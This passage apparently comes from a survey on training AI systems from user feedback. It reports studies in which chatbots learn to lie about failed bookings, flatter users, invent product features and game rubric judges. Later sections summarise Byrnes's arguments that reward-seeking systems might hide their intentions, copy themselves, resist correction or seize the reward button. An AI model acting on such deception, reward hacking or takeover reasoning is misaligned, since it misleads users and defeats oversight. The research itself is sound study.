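This method requires the developer to know which features the person thinks about, how they appear in each trajectory, and what the person believes after each observation. A developer who mistook the first user's 90% for 60% would calculate a weight of 0.6 for the seat instead of 0.4. Lang and Forré also assume that the person reports exact values, such as 0.86 and 0.36, whereas thumbs ratings would give only one yes and one no.

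Lang and Forré relax the first requirement by allowing a broader model of the person's beliefs, as long as it can represent everything the true model can. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large pretrained network, which may already contain most of the concepts people use. They present no experiment that tests this preliminary proposal.

### What language models learn from thumbs

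Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on a task very similar to the train booking. A simulated user asks for a ticket, the chatbot calls a booking tool, and the tool returns an error that the user can't see. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and the same model played the user. In each round, Williams and colleagues collected conversations rated thumbs up or thumbs down and trained the chatbot on them with KTO, which learns directly from single labels.

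Users tended to press thumbs down when the chatbot mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of travelling, or kept asking for details as though it had never called the tool. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour when trained on this kind of feedback.

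Another task tested what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. Simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most gave a thumbs up for sound advice, but 2% gave one for encouragement to give in. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from the description of their character and encourage only them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

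Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing safety examples into the training data, did little in the therapy task, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about the result, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

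These results show that training quickly produces such behaviour if some users reward it, but not how often real people would, because the users were simulated. The booking result is easier to apply to real services than the therapy result, because even a sensible user can't see a hidden tool call. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with real people in lower-stakes tasks.

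The best-known case from a real product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

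OpenAI doesn't say how much of the problem came from thumbs ratings. It calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Before release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI released it. That trial also measured thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If people like being flattered, a model that learned to flatter them from their ratings will also do well in a test based on their ratings.

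Experiments confirm that people tend to like flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, including actions that involved deception or manipulation. In two experiments with 1,604 people, one of which had participants discuss a real conflict of their own, participants rated the flattering answers higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again. Unlike the user with no seat, these people could read everything they were rating, so showing them more of the model's work might not have changed their ratings.

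In 2026, Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings from Claude users. Conversations they flagged as having a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, in ways the user would regret, received a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply, so replacing users' ratings with such a model's wouldn't reliably solve the problem. The flag marks only a potential for harm, so these users may not have ended up worse off. Sharma and colleagues also say some people may have a lasting wish to defer to an AI system, in which case their thumbs up would reflect what they want.

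Whether a mistaken thumbs up counts as an error depends on what the developer wants to measure. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* predicts how satisfied people are with the AI summaries above search results, and treats users' five-point scores as the correct answers. Those scores make sense as a target for predicting satisfaction, but a user who believes a false summary will give it a high score, and a search engine trained on the predictions would learn to produce more summaries like that one.

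### Judging after the outcome is known

A user who rates the train booking after the journey knows whether there was a seat. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this kind of hindsight changes what a system learns. Its chatbot advises shoppers who need a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. It has a table of every product's features, while the shopper has to ask about them. A shopper who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid.

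To train the chatbot, a larger language model played the shopper and chose the better of two conversations. In one version, it judged the conversations as soon as the shopper had decided what to buy. Satisfaction ratings rose throughout training while the shoppers' true scores fell below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In the other version, the simulated shopper first found out whether the product met the requirement, and satisfaction and true scores rose together.

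Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with the help of one of two chatbots. Participants rated the service from one to five after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers kept or returned the product, and the regret rate is how often they returned it.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on judgements with hindsight |
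|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, about a twentieth of the usual spread between participants. For the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, these ratings had no significant correlation with how well the purchase turned out. The other chatbot's ratings did correlate with it, apparently because that chatbot had told shoppers the truth and they knew what they were buying.

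Liang and colleagues used simulated outcomes in training because letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical. They argue that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect because it generates the outcome without using what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating. Mistakes in the simulation make the feedback less accurate, but they don't reward the chatbot for misleading anyone.

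In this shop, the simulation only had to check one requirement against a table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes that unfold over many stages would need a more elaborate simulation. People may also never discover some consequences. A traveller notices a missing seat, but a website owner may never learn that an assistant's code exposed customers' data, and would still be satisfied a year later.

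### Would a ten-point rating help?

A rating of nine out of ten from the user in the train example would have misled the developer just as much. Liang and colleagues' shoppers used a five-level scale, and their first ratings still didn't distinguish good advice from bad. The choice to keep or return a product was binary, but it clearly separated the chatbots because buyers made it after learning the facts. In these cases, adding levels to the scale doesn't help because the problem is what the person knows.

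A one-bit signal can cause a separate problem even when users have no false beliefs. Suppose users have learned that the silent assistant reserves a seat 70% of the time and never says whether it succeeded. They value each of its bookings at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, which is the bookings' true average value. Lang and colleagues note that a person who knows the system's policy and reasons perfectly will always get this average right, although they consider such a person unrealistic.

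| | Honest assistant | Silent assistant |
|---|---|---|
| True average value | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Average graded rating, if users expect a seat 90% of the time | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Average graded rating, if users correctly expect one 70% of the time | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Share of thumbs up, in either case | 70% | 100% |

If users rated the assistants on a fine scale, those with correct expectations would rate the honest one higher. But the silent assistant's 0.69 is above the threshold of 0.5, so they still give it a thumbs up every time. Because it never mentions the seat, they can't tell the bad bookings from the good ones, and the average is good enough for a thumbs up. An assistant trained to maximize the number of thumbs up would therefore learn to withhold information even from users it can't fool.

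A graded rating fixes this second problem but not the first. If users expect a seat 90% of the time, the silent assistant scores higher on both kinds of signal. The developer then has to correct that expectation, by showing users whether they have a seat or by asking them after the journey.

### Satisfaction as a guide to the reward

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes a different use for satisfaction reports. Silver and Sutton, both pioneers of reinforcement learning, expect future systems to learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human data. They object to rewards that depend on a person judging an action before its consequences are known, because a system trained this way can't discover strategies whose value the rater doesn't recognise.

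They would base rewards on what happens in the world, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results. People can also provide these "grounded" rewards by reporting on something they have experienced. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. By this standard, a thumbs up on a train booking confirmation comes too early, and would be grounded only if the person gave it after the journey.

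No single measurement covers everything a user might want, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine several. For a user who asks to get fitter, the network might calculate a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and training would adjust the network to "identify and correct any misalignment". Satisfaction would be the overall goal, but the measurements would provide most of the day-to-day feedback. This would make good use of a signal that carries little information, because a few satisfaction reports would only have to select among plentiful measurements.

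Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align this type of system, replies in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn by reinforcement from experience, but he expects the proposed rewards to produce a system indifferent to whether people live or die.

One problem is that a capable system will find ways to earn reward that nobody intended. If the reward depends on steps recorded by a fitness tracker, the system could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on the user's actual exercise, the system could force the user to exercise. Developers deal with such problems today by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes thinks this will keep working for some time. But a system good enough at planning would expect the developers to intervene and prepare for it, for example by hiding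 its intentions or copying itself elsewhere.

Another premise is that the system may come to pursue something other than its reward. Such systems usually choose between plans using a learned estimate of each plan's value, and the actual reward corrects that estimate only afterwards. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they judge taking it to be a bad plan. They never try it, so the pleasure it would give them can't change their minds. A system could likewise avoid whatever would correct its goals, or carry out an irreversible plan before any correction arrives.

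Byrnes also argues that we shouldn't expect such a system to be kind by default. Most people care about others because of innate social drives, and today's language models pick up much of their behaviour from human writing. A system that learned mainly from its own experience would have neither influence. It could learn what people feel and use that knowledge only to increase its reward. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would reproduce the human drives.

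Silver and Sutton's proposal offers an answer to the first premise. If the system forced a user to exercise, the user would report being dissatisfied, and training would change the reward. But this only works if the report stays honest and arrives in time. If satisfaction is the overall goal, the system also gains from anything that raises reported satisfaction, including deception and threats. Silver and Sutton could respond that faulty rewards make a system less useful, so developers will have to fix them to sell it. However, that gives developers a reason to fix only the faults that users notice.

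The experiments with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings support part of Byrnes's case, since Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to mislead users despite being small models with little ability to plan ahead. But the experiments don't test his more serious claim, that a system would deceive its developers and resist correction to protect its goals. Training on conversations of up to ten steps did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Byrnes says his conclusion doesn't apply to today's language models, and he takes their apparent friendliness as some evidence that they really are friendly.

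### A system that wants the button pressed

In a separate post, *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers the simplest version of learning from satisfaction. A person gives the reward by pressing a physical button on a wall when they are happy with the work. He calls this a terrible plan, but he expects people to try it and wants to know how far it would get before it failed.

Byrnes thinks such a system would come to want the button pressed, as long as its designers took certain steps. The system should already understand the world well, and it should see the person press the button, for example on video. Each press then comes just before the reward, so the system easily learns to connect the two. The designers should also switch off other motives, such as curiosity, or make them much weaker. He expects a few presses to be enough, much as one good meal is enough to make a person go to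 some trouble to return to a restaurant.

A system like this could do a lot of useful work. In his example, the owner gives it $100,000 and promises to press the button if it turns the money into $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, the owner waits a year before pressing and uses that time to check for crimes and other trickery. This is hindsight judgement on a large scale, and it would catch many faults that an immediate thumbs up would miss.

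But the system's goal is to have the button pressed, not to help the owner. Once it can, it gains more by taking control of the button, or of the person who presses it, than by working. It would also have a reason to remove anyone who might interfere later. A system whose goal was a ten on a dial would have the same reasons to seize the dial, so the problem is not limited to yes-or-no signals.

One reader doubted that the system would go on wanting the button to be pressed. The reader argued that people addicted to a drug often wish they weren't, or look for a better drug, so a more intelligent system might try to remove the desire or develop a strange variation of it. Byrnes replied that people want to quit because the drug competes with other things they care about, and the designers he describes would have switched those off. He accepted that the desire could spread to similar things,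 such as other red buttons. He is also unsure what the system would do with power, and suggests that it might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it or make more buttons.

Designers could instead hide the button by pausing the system while a person reads its work and then delivering the reward directly. With no visible button to pursue, the system would find the work itself satisfying. Byrnes still expects it to seek power, because it would find its own version of good work satisfying, not the person's.

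The most hopeful use Byrnes considers is temporary. The owner could keep the button secure for as long as possible and ask the system for a better way to align AI, promising to press the button if the answer is good. But the owner would also press it for a convincing plan that doesn't work, and human experts already disagree about which plans would work. A second copy of the system could argue against the plan, and the owner could reward whichever copy was more persuasive. Byrnes finds this idea more interesting than he used to, but he expects it to fail because both copies would gain more by working together to take over the buttons.

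## Signals that say more than yes or no

More detailed feedback doesn't help when a user wrongly believes the assistant reserved a seat, because the user would only describe the same false belief in more detail. But it can make a thumbs down less ambiguous. Suppose the confirmation is complete this time. It lists a train that arrives at 8.40 and costs 35 pounds, with one change and no reserved seat, and the user presses thumbs down. The developer could instead have asked for several yes-or-no answers, a mark on the part of the confirmation that is wrong, or a written comment, or could have asked for nothing and recorded how the user read the confirmation.

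### Separate answers on named criteria

If the assistant meets each of ten requirements in 90% of its bookings, separate answers about each requirement give up to 4.7 bits of information per booking, compared with 0.93 bits for a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole booking. But somebody has to choose the questions, and a user asked all ten may not answer any.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, takes its yes-or-no questions from comments that people have already written. It uses "principle" to mean any quality of an answer that someone can judge yes or no, such as accuracy or readability. If a reviewer writes that some code is correct but lacks comments, the method records a yes for accuracy and a no for including comments.

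Wang and colleagues started with 40,821 prompts, each with two answers. Up to three people had written 50 to 250 words about each answer. A language model extracted principles from these comments, quoted the passage that supported each one, and marked whether the answer met it with yes, no or partly. The researchers dropped the 13.8% marked "partly", because the word could mean anything from 10% to 90%. They then kept a principle only if every other reviewer of the same answer had raised a similar one. This was the strictest filter, and about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles remained. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority view matched the extracted verdict 88.9% of the time.

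A reward model then learned to predict yes or no from the prompt, the answer and one principle. Its reward is

log P(yes) − log P(no)

This is the log-odds of a success classifier, but for one named criterion instead of overall satisfaction. The table shows how often each reward model ranked the better answer higher on two standard benchmarks.

| What the reward model learned from | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
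|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of two answers | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| One verdict per answer, helpful or not | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Named principles, tested with "accuracy" throughout | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Named principles, tested with the best-fitting one | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The second row is closest to a satisfaction label, and it slightly beats the ordinary preference model in the first. Named principles do best, but much of their advantage depends on choosing the right principle. The researchers gave the reward model the one that suited each category of test question. When they used "accuracy" for everything, the advantage over a single verdict shrank to two points on RM-Bench and disappeared on JudgeBench.

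A slower version reasons in words before answering. It scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, the highest score on the JudgeBench leaderboard in September 2025. But on a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built to test principles such as clarity and lack of repetition, it scored 83.8%, below both the fast version (91.6%) and the preference model (89.5%). The researchers suspect reasoning models focus too much on correctness.

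Wang and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also used the slower version to train a language model with 32 billion weights. The model's score on Arena Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% after training with the preference model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback's format, because the preference model gave its scores without reasoning first.

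### Rubrics as rewards

With a rubric, somebody writes the criteria before the system attempts the task. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, usually with a reference answer to work from. In one version, another model judges each criterion yes or no, and the reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

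where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weight w_j is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. An expert's effort goes into the reference answer or the rubric, and a model can then judge any number of attempts.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the approach on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. A model trained on plain scores from 1 to 10 reached 23.9%, and one trained with model-written rubrics reached 32.0%. Giving the rubric writer a reference answer raised this to 35.9%, close to the 34.8% reached with rubrics written by people. The plain scores already had ten levels, not just two, so the gain seems to come from naming the criteria rather than from a finer scale. For the rubric-trained models, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10 instead of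 using the formula above. This generally worked better than adding up separate verdicts.

Rubrics can also supplement an automatic check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps in mathematical solutions whose final answer is correct.

Adding up criteria can let minor successes make up for a major failure. Suppose a booking rubric has arrival time and fare as essential, the seat as important, and four optional extras, such as a station map and a weather forecast. A booking that meets the three requirements and includes no extras scores 2.7/3.9, or 0.69. A booking that arrives late but includes every extra scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74.

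In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training with summed criteria made a model's answers in medical consultations cover more of the rubric. But the answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria that had not been used in training. One answer about an emergency advised calling 911 only after 2,165 characters of other text. The paper proposes grouping the criteria into a few broader dimensions before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead scores all attempts at a question on the same random selection of its criteria, so that the model can't rely on a fixed template.

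The judge can also be wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion weights using either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the judge had newly begun to give credit and measured how often three leading models all rejected that credit.

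| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the three models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. A judge can therefore be less accurate on answers from a policy trained against it than on ordinary answers.

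Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or was merely on the right topic. For the train booking, such a judge might mark the criterion "a refundable ticket in the quiet coach" as met because the ticket was refundable, even if the seat was in another coach.

Even the strong judge didn't guarantee better answers. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A rubric can miss such faults when most of its criteria reward an answer for including something, as they did here.

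Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training that takes less compute. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probability it assigns to the same answers without the rubric. This gap followed the three models' scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of their peak.

### Marks on the part that is wrong

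A person can also point to a fault, even one that nobody listed in advance. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), raters marked points on an image where something looked implausible or didn't match the prompt. Each point covers a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. The raters also labelled the words of the prompt that the image had failed to follow, and gave the image four scores from 1 to 5.

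That disc covers about 1/127 of a square image. If a fault were equally likely to be anywhere, one mark would give about 7 bits of information about the fault's position. The true figure is lower, because raters miss the exact spot and faults tend to occur in predictable places, such as hands.

A model can suggest where an output is wrong and leave people to check. In *Mismatch Quest* (2023), one model described how an image differed from its caption and another located the difference in the image. Three raters, paid $18 an hour, judged whether the results were correct. The researchers kept only the 66% of cases on which all three agreed.

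It is less clear whether such detail trains a better reward model. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested detailed feedback on about 5,000 generated images, using scores for whole images instead of marks on parts of them. Nine people rated their satisfaction with each image from 1 to 4. One reward model learned directly from the average rating. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as brightness, distortion and whether the image contained the right objects, then combined them into an overall score.

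The model that learned directly from the average predicted people's satisfaction better than any of the detailed ones. Its advantage was larger when Collins and colleagues counted each attribute as a separate cost. But when people compared images picked by the two kinds of model, they preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's 24.9%, and were unsure the rest of the time.

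Another AI system supplied the attribute scores, so these results don't show that detailed human feedback is useless. The simpler signal averaged nine ratings, so it was also richer than a thumbs up.

A second experiment supports a different explanation, that the attributes were the wrong ones. Collins and colleagues defined a "good" image by an artificial rule based on three attributes. A model that learned from those three did better than one that learned from the verdict alone. Adding the other five attributes helped little, and a model that learned only from attributes outside the rule did much worse. For the train booking, detailed questions about the carriage's cleanliness would add work without explaining a complaint about the missing seat.

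### Feedback in words

In a written comment, a person can identify a fault and explain it. Imitation learning from language feedback, a method from 2023, uses such comments to train a model. A person comments on the model's answer, and a language model writes several revisions. Another model, or a set of unit tests if the answer is code, selects the best revision. The original model then learns to produce that revision when given the same instruction.

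The method's developers argue that binary evaluation leaves the goal ambiguous. If a person prefers the attempt in which a simulated robot ran to the right and reached a target, the preference doesn't show whether they liked the direction or the result. A comment such as "you should always run to the target" would show that they cared about reaching the target.

In a summarization test with 5,000 samples of feedback, one round of this training worked better than training a model to imitate human-written summaries. It did worse than generating 64 summaries and choosing the one scored highest by a reward model trained on comparisons. Combining the two methods worked best, which suggests that the comments and comparisons provided partly different information. Comparisons had a practical advantage because the reward model trained on them could score new summaries, while each further revision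 needed another comment. A model could write the comments instead, but in the tests on code, model-written feedback was often irrelevant or wrong, and human feedback identified more bugs.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, propose using comments without revisions. Their model learns to predict the answer, a, from the instruction, c, and the comment the answer received, v. With enough data, this approaches Bayes' rule:

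π(a | c, v) ∝ π_ref(a | c) × P(v | c, a)

Here π_ref is the original model, and the last factor is the probability that the answer receives that comment. Luo and colleagues call the result a feedback-conditional policy. After training, a user supplies the comment they hope to make, and the model writes an answer likely to receive it.

For example, suppose an assistant reserves a seat in 10% of its bookings. Users write "good, a reserved seat" after 90% of those bookings and, by mistake, after 1% of the others. The ideal policy, given that comment as its target, reserves a seat 0.09/(0.09 + 0.009), or 91%, of the time. The model also learns from the comments on bookings without a seat what to avoid when it receives a positive target.

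Luo and colleagues add a second stage in which the model writes answers to match positive comments, receives new comments on those answers and trains again. They tested the method on mathematics with a seven-billion-parameter model. GPT-5-nano wrote the comments and supplied numerical scores for comparison.

| Training | Average score on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Comments, first stage only | 28.8% |
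| Only the model's correct answers | 30.4% |
| Numerical scores, by reinforcement learning | 38.4% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% |

Comments worked as well as scores, but not clearly better. The model did learn what the comments meant. On one test, it got 68.5% when given a positive comment and 17.1% when given one that called the answer incoherent.

The experiment also used numbers at two points, although the method is meant to avoid them. Luo and colleagues kept only problems that the model had sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and they used GPT-5-nano's scores to choose which comments counted as positive. A service that had only users' comments would need another way to select problems and positive comments.

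The wording of comments can also make training unstable. When positive comments praised short answers, the model wrote shorter ones, which earned more praise for brevity. Removing comments about length stopped this.

### Watching instead of asking

Passive signals require no judgement from the user. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* recorded where 59 paid workers looked and moved the mouse while reading chatbots' answers. The workers also said which of two answers they preferred. A reward model that used only the text predicted their choice 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding only eye movements raised this to 61%, adding only mouse movements raised it to 63%, and adding both raised it to 64%.

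The researchers then used the predictions to train eight small language models, and a model-based judge scored the results from 1 to 10. Predictions from the text raised the average score by 0.12 points, and predictions that used mouse data but not eye movements raised it by 0.35. Adding eye movements reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam data were noisy. The workers' stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11, but the researchers used a different training method for them because they came without a measure of confidence.

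Mouse tracking needs no special equipment. Eye tracking required workers to allow access to their webcam, position their head inside a box on the screen and calibrate the system in each session. All the workers consented to the recording, but the paper warns that companies might collect such data without permission. A reward model of this kind must also be trained on people's stated preferences, and it can score a new answer only after someone has read it.

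The mouse is most informative when an answer is long enough to make people scroll. On short answers, its position was only weakly related to where people were looking, so it would probably be of little use for a four-line train confirmation.

### What the train booking would have revealed

Each format would have added something different to the user's thumbs down.

| Format | What the user provides | What the developer learns | What remains unclear |
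|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | Thumbs down | The booking wasn't good enough | Everything else |
| Three separate answers | Time yes, fare yes, seat no | The booking failed on the seat | Whether the change of trains also mattered |
| Marks | Highlights "no reserved seat" and "one change" | The user objects to both | Which matters more, and why |
| Comment | "I need to work on the way. I'd pay five pounds more for a seat on a direct train." | The reason, and a trade-off for next time | Whether this holds for other journeys |
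| Mouse and eyes | A long pause on the line about the seat | The line attracted attention | Whether the user minded |

If the confirmation had left out the seat, most of these formats would have revealed nothing about it. A direct question about the seat might have worked, because it could have prompted the user to notice the omission.

### What the extra detail costs

The most obvious drawback of more detailed feedback is the time it takes. In Collins and colleagues' study, people took 53 seconds on average to compare two images overall, and 186 seconds to compare them on all eight image attributes. A comment of 50 to 250 words takes about one to six minutes to write at 40 words a minute. More levels on a rating scale can be worth the extra second they take, but it isn't clear that a long comment is worth several minutes of a user's time. Few users give even a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so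 fewer still would write a paragraph.

Raters may also apply detailed criteria less consistently. When Collins and colleagues asked people to compare images, they were unsure which was more disturbing or funnier more than 80% of the time, but unsure about distortion only 31% of the time, so consistency depends heavily on the question. Free comments have a related problem. Reviewers often mention different things, so Wang and colleagues' filter, which requires agreement, removes concerns that only one person has. This makes the data cleaner but could remove what a particular user cares about.

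A model then has to interpret the feedback, and may misread it. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong. Luo and colleagues also tried the same brief comments with an older method that uses critiques differently, and it lowered the average mathematics score from 27.0% to 9.1%.

Finally, many systems reduce the richer feedback to a single number before training. If a rubric gives ten requirements equal weight and the assistant meets each 90% of the time, the total score carries about 1.8 of the 4.7 bits of information in the separate answers. It shows how many requirements failed but not which ones. This is a strong objection to the claim that rubrics solve credit assignment, but the developer still has the separate answers and can use them to see which fault to fix. The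 developer can also change the weights without asking anyone to judge the work again.

### Starting simple and adding words

Suhr and Artzi, whose game partner learned from players' button presses, suggest starting with such simple signals to build up a system's command of language, then gradually switching to feedback in words. They did not test this plan.

Their reason for starting simple applies less to today's language models, which can already interpret comments before anyone gives them feedback, so cost is now the better reason to start with a yes-or-no button. In the 2023 work on summaries, only the largest model tested, with 175 billion weights, could learn from comments. Two years later, Luo and colleagues got a model with seven billion weights to do so.

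The order still makes sense, because labels carry less information as a system improves. The developer probably knows the main faults already when half of all bookings fail, but once 90% succeed, the remaining failures are more likely to need an explanation.

A developer could therefore ask for a comment only after a thumbs down. If a thumb takes 4 seconds and a comment takes a minute, feedback would take an average of 10 seconds per booking at a 90% success rate, compared with 64 seconds if everyone were asked for both. Luo and colleagues suggest treating missing feedback as a neutral comment, which would let the developer use the remaining bookings as well.

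This design would miss users who are satisfied by mistake, since someone who wrongly believes there is a seat presses thumbs up and never sees the second question. The developer would also have to ask a random sample of satisfied users that question, preferably after the journey.
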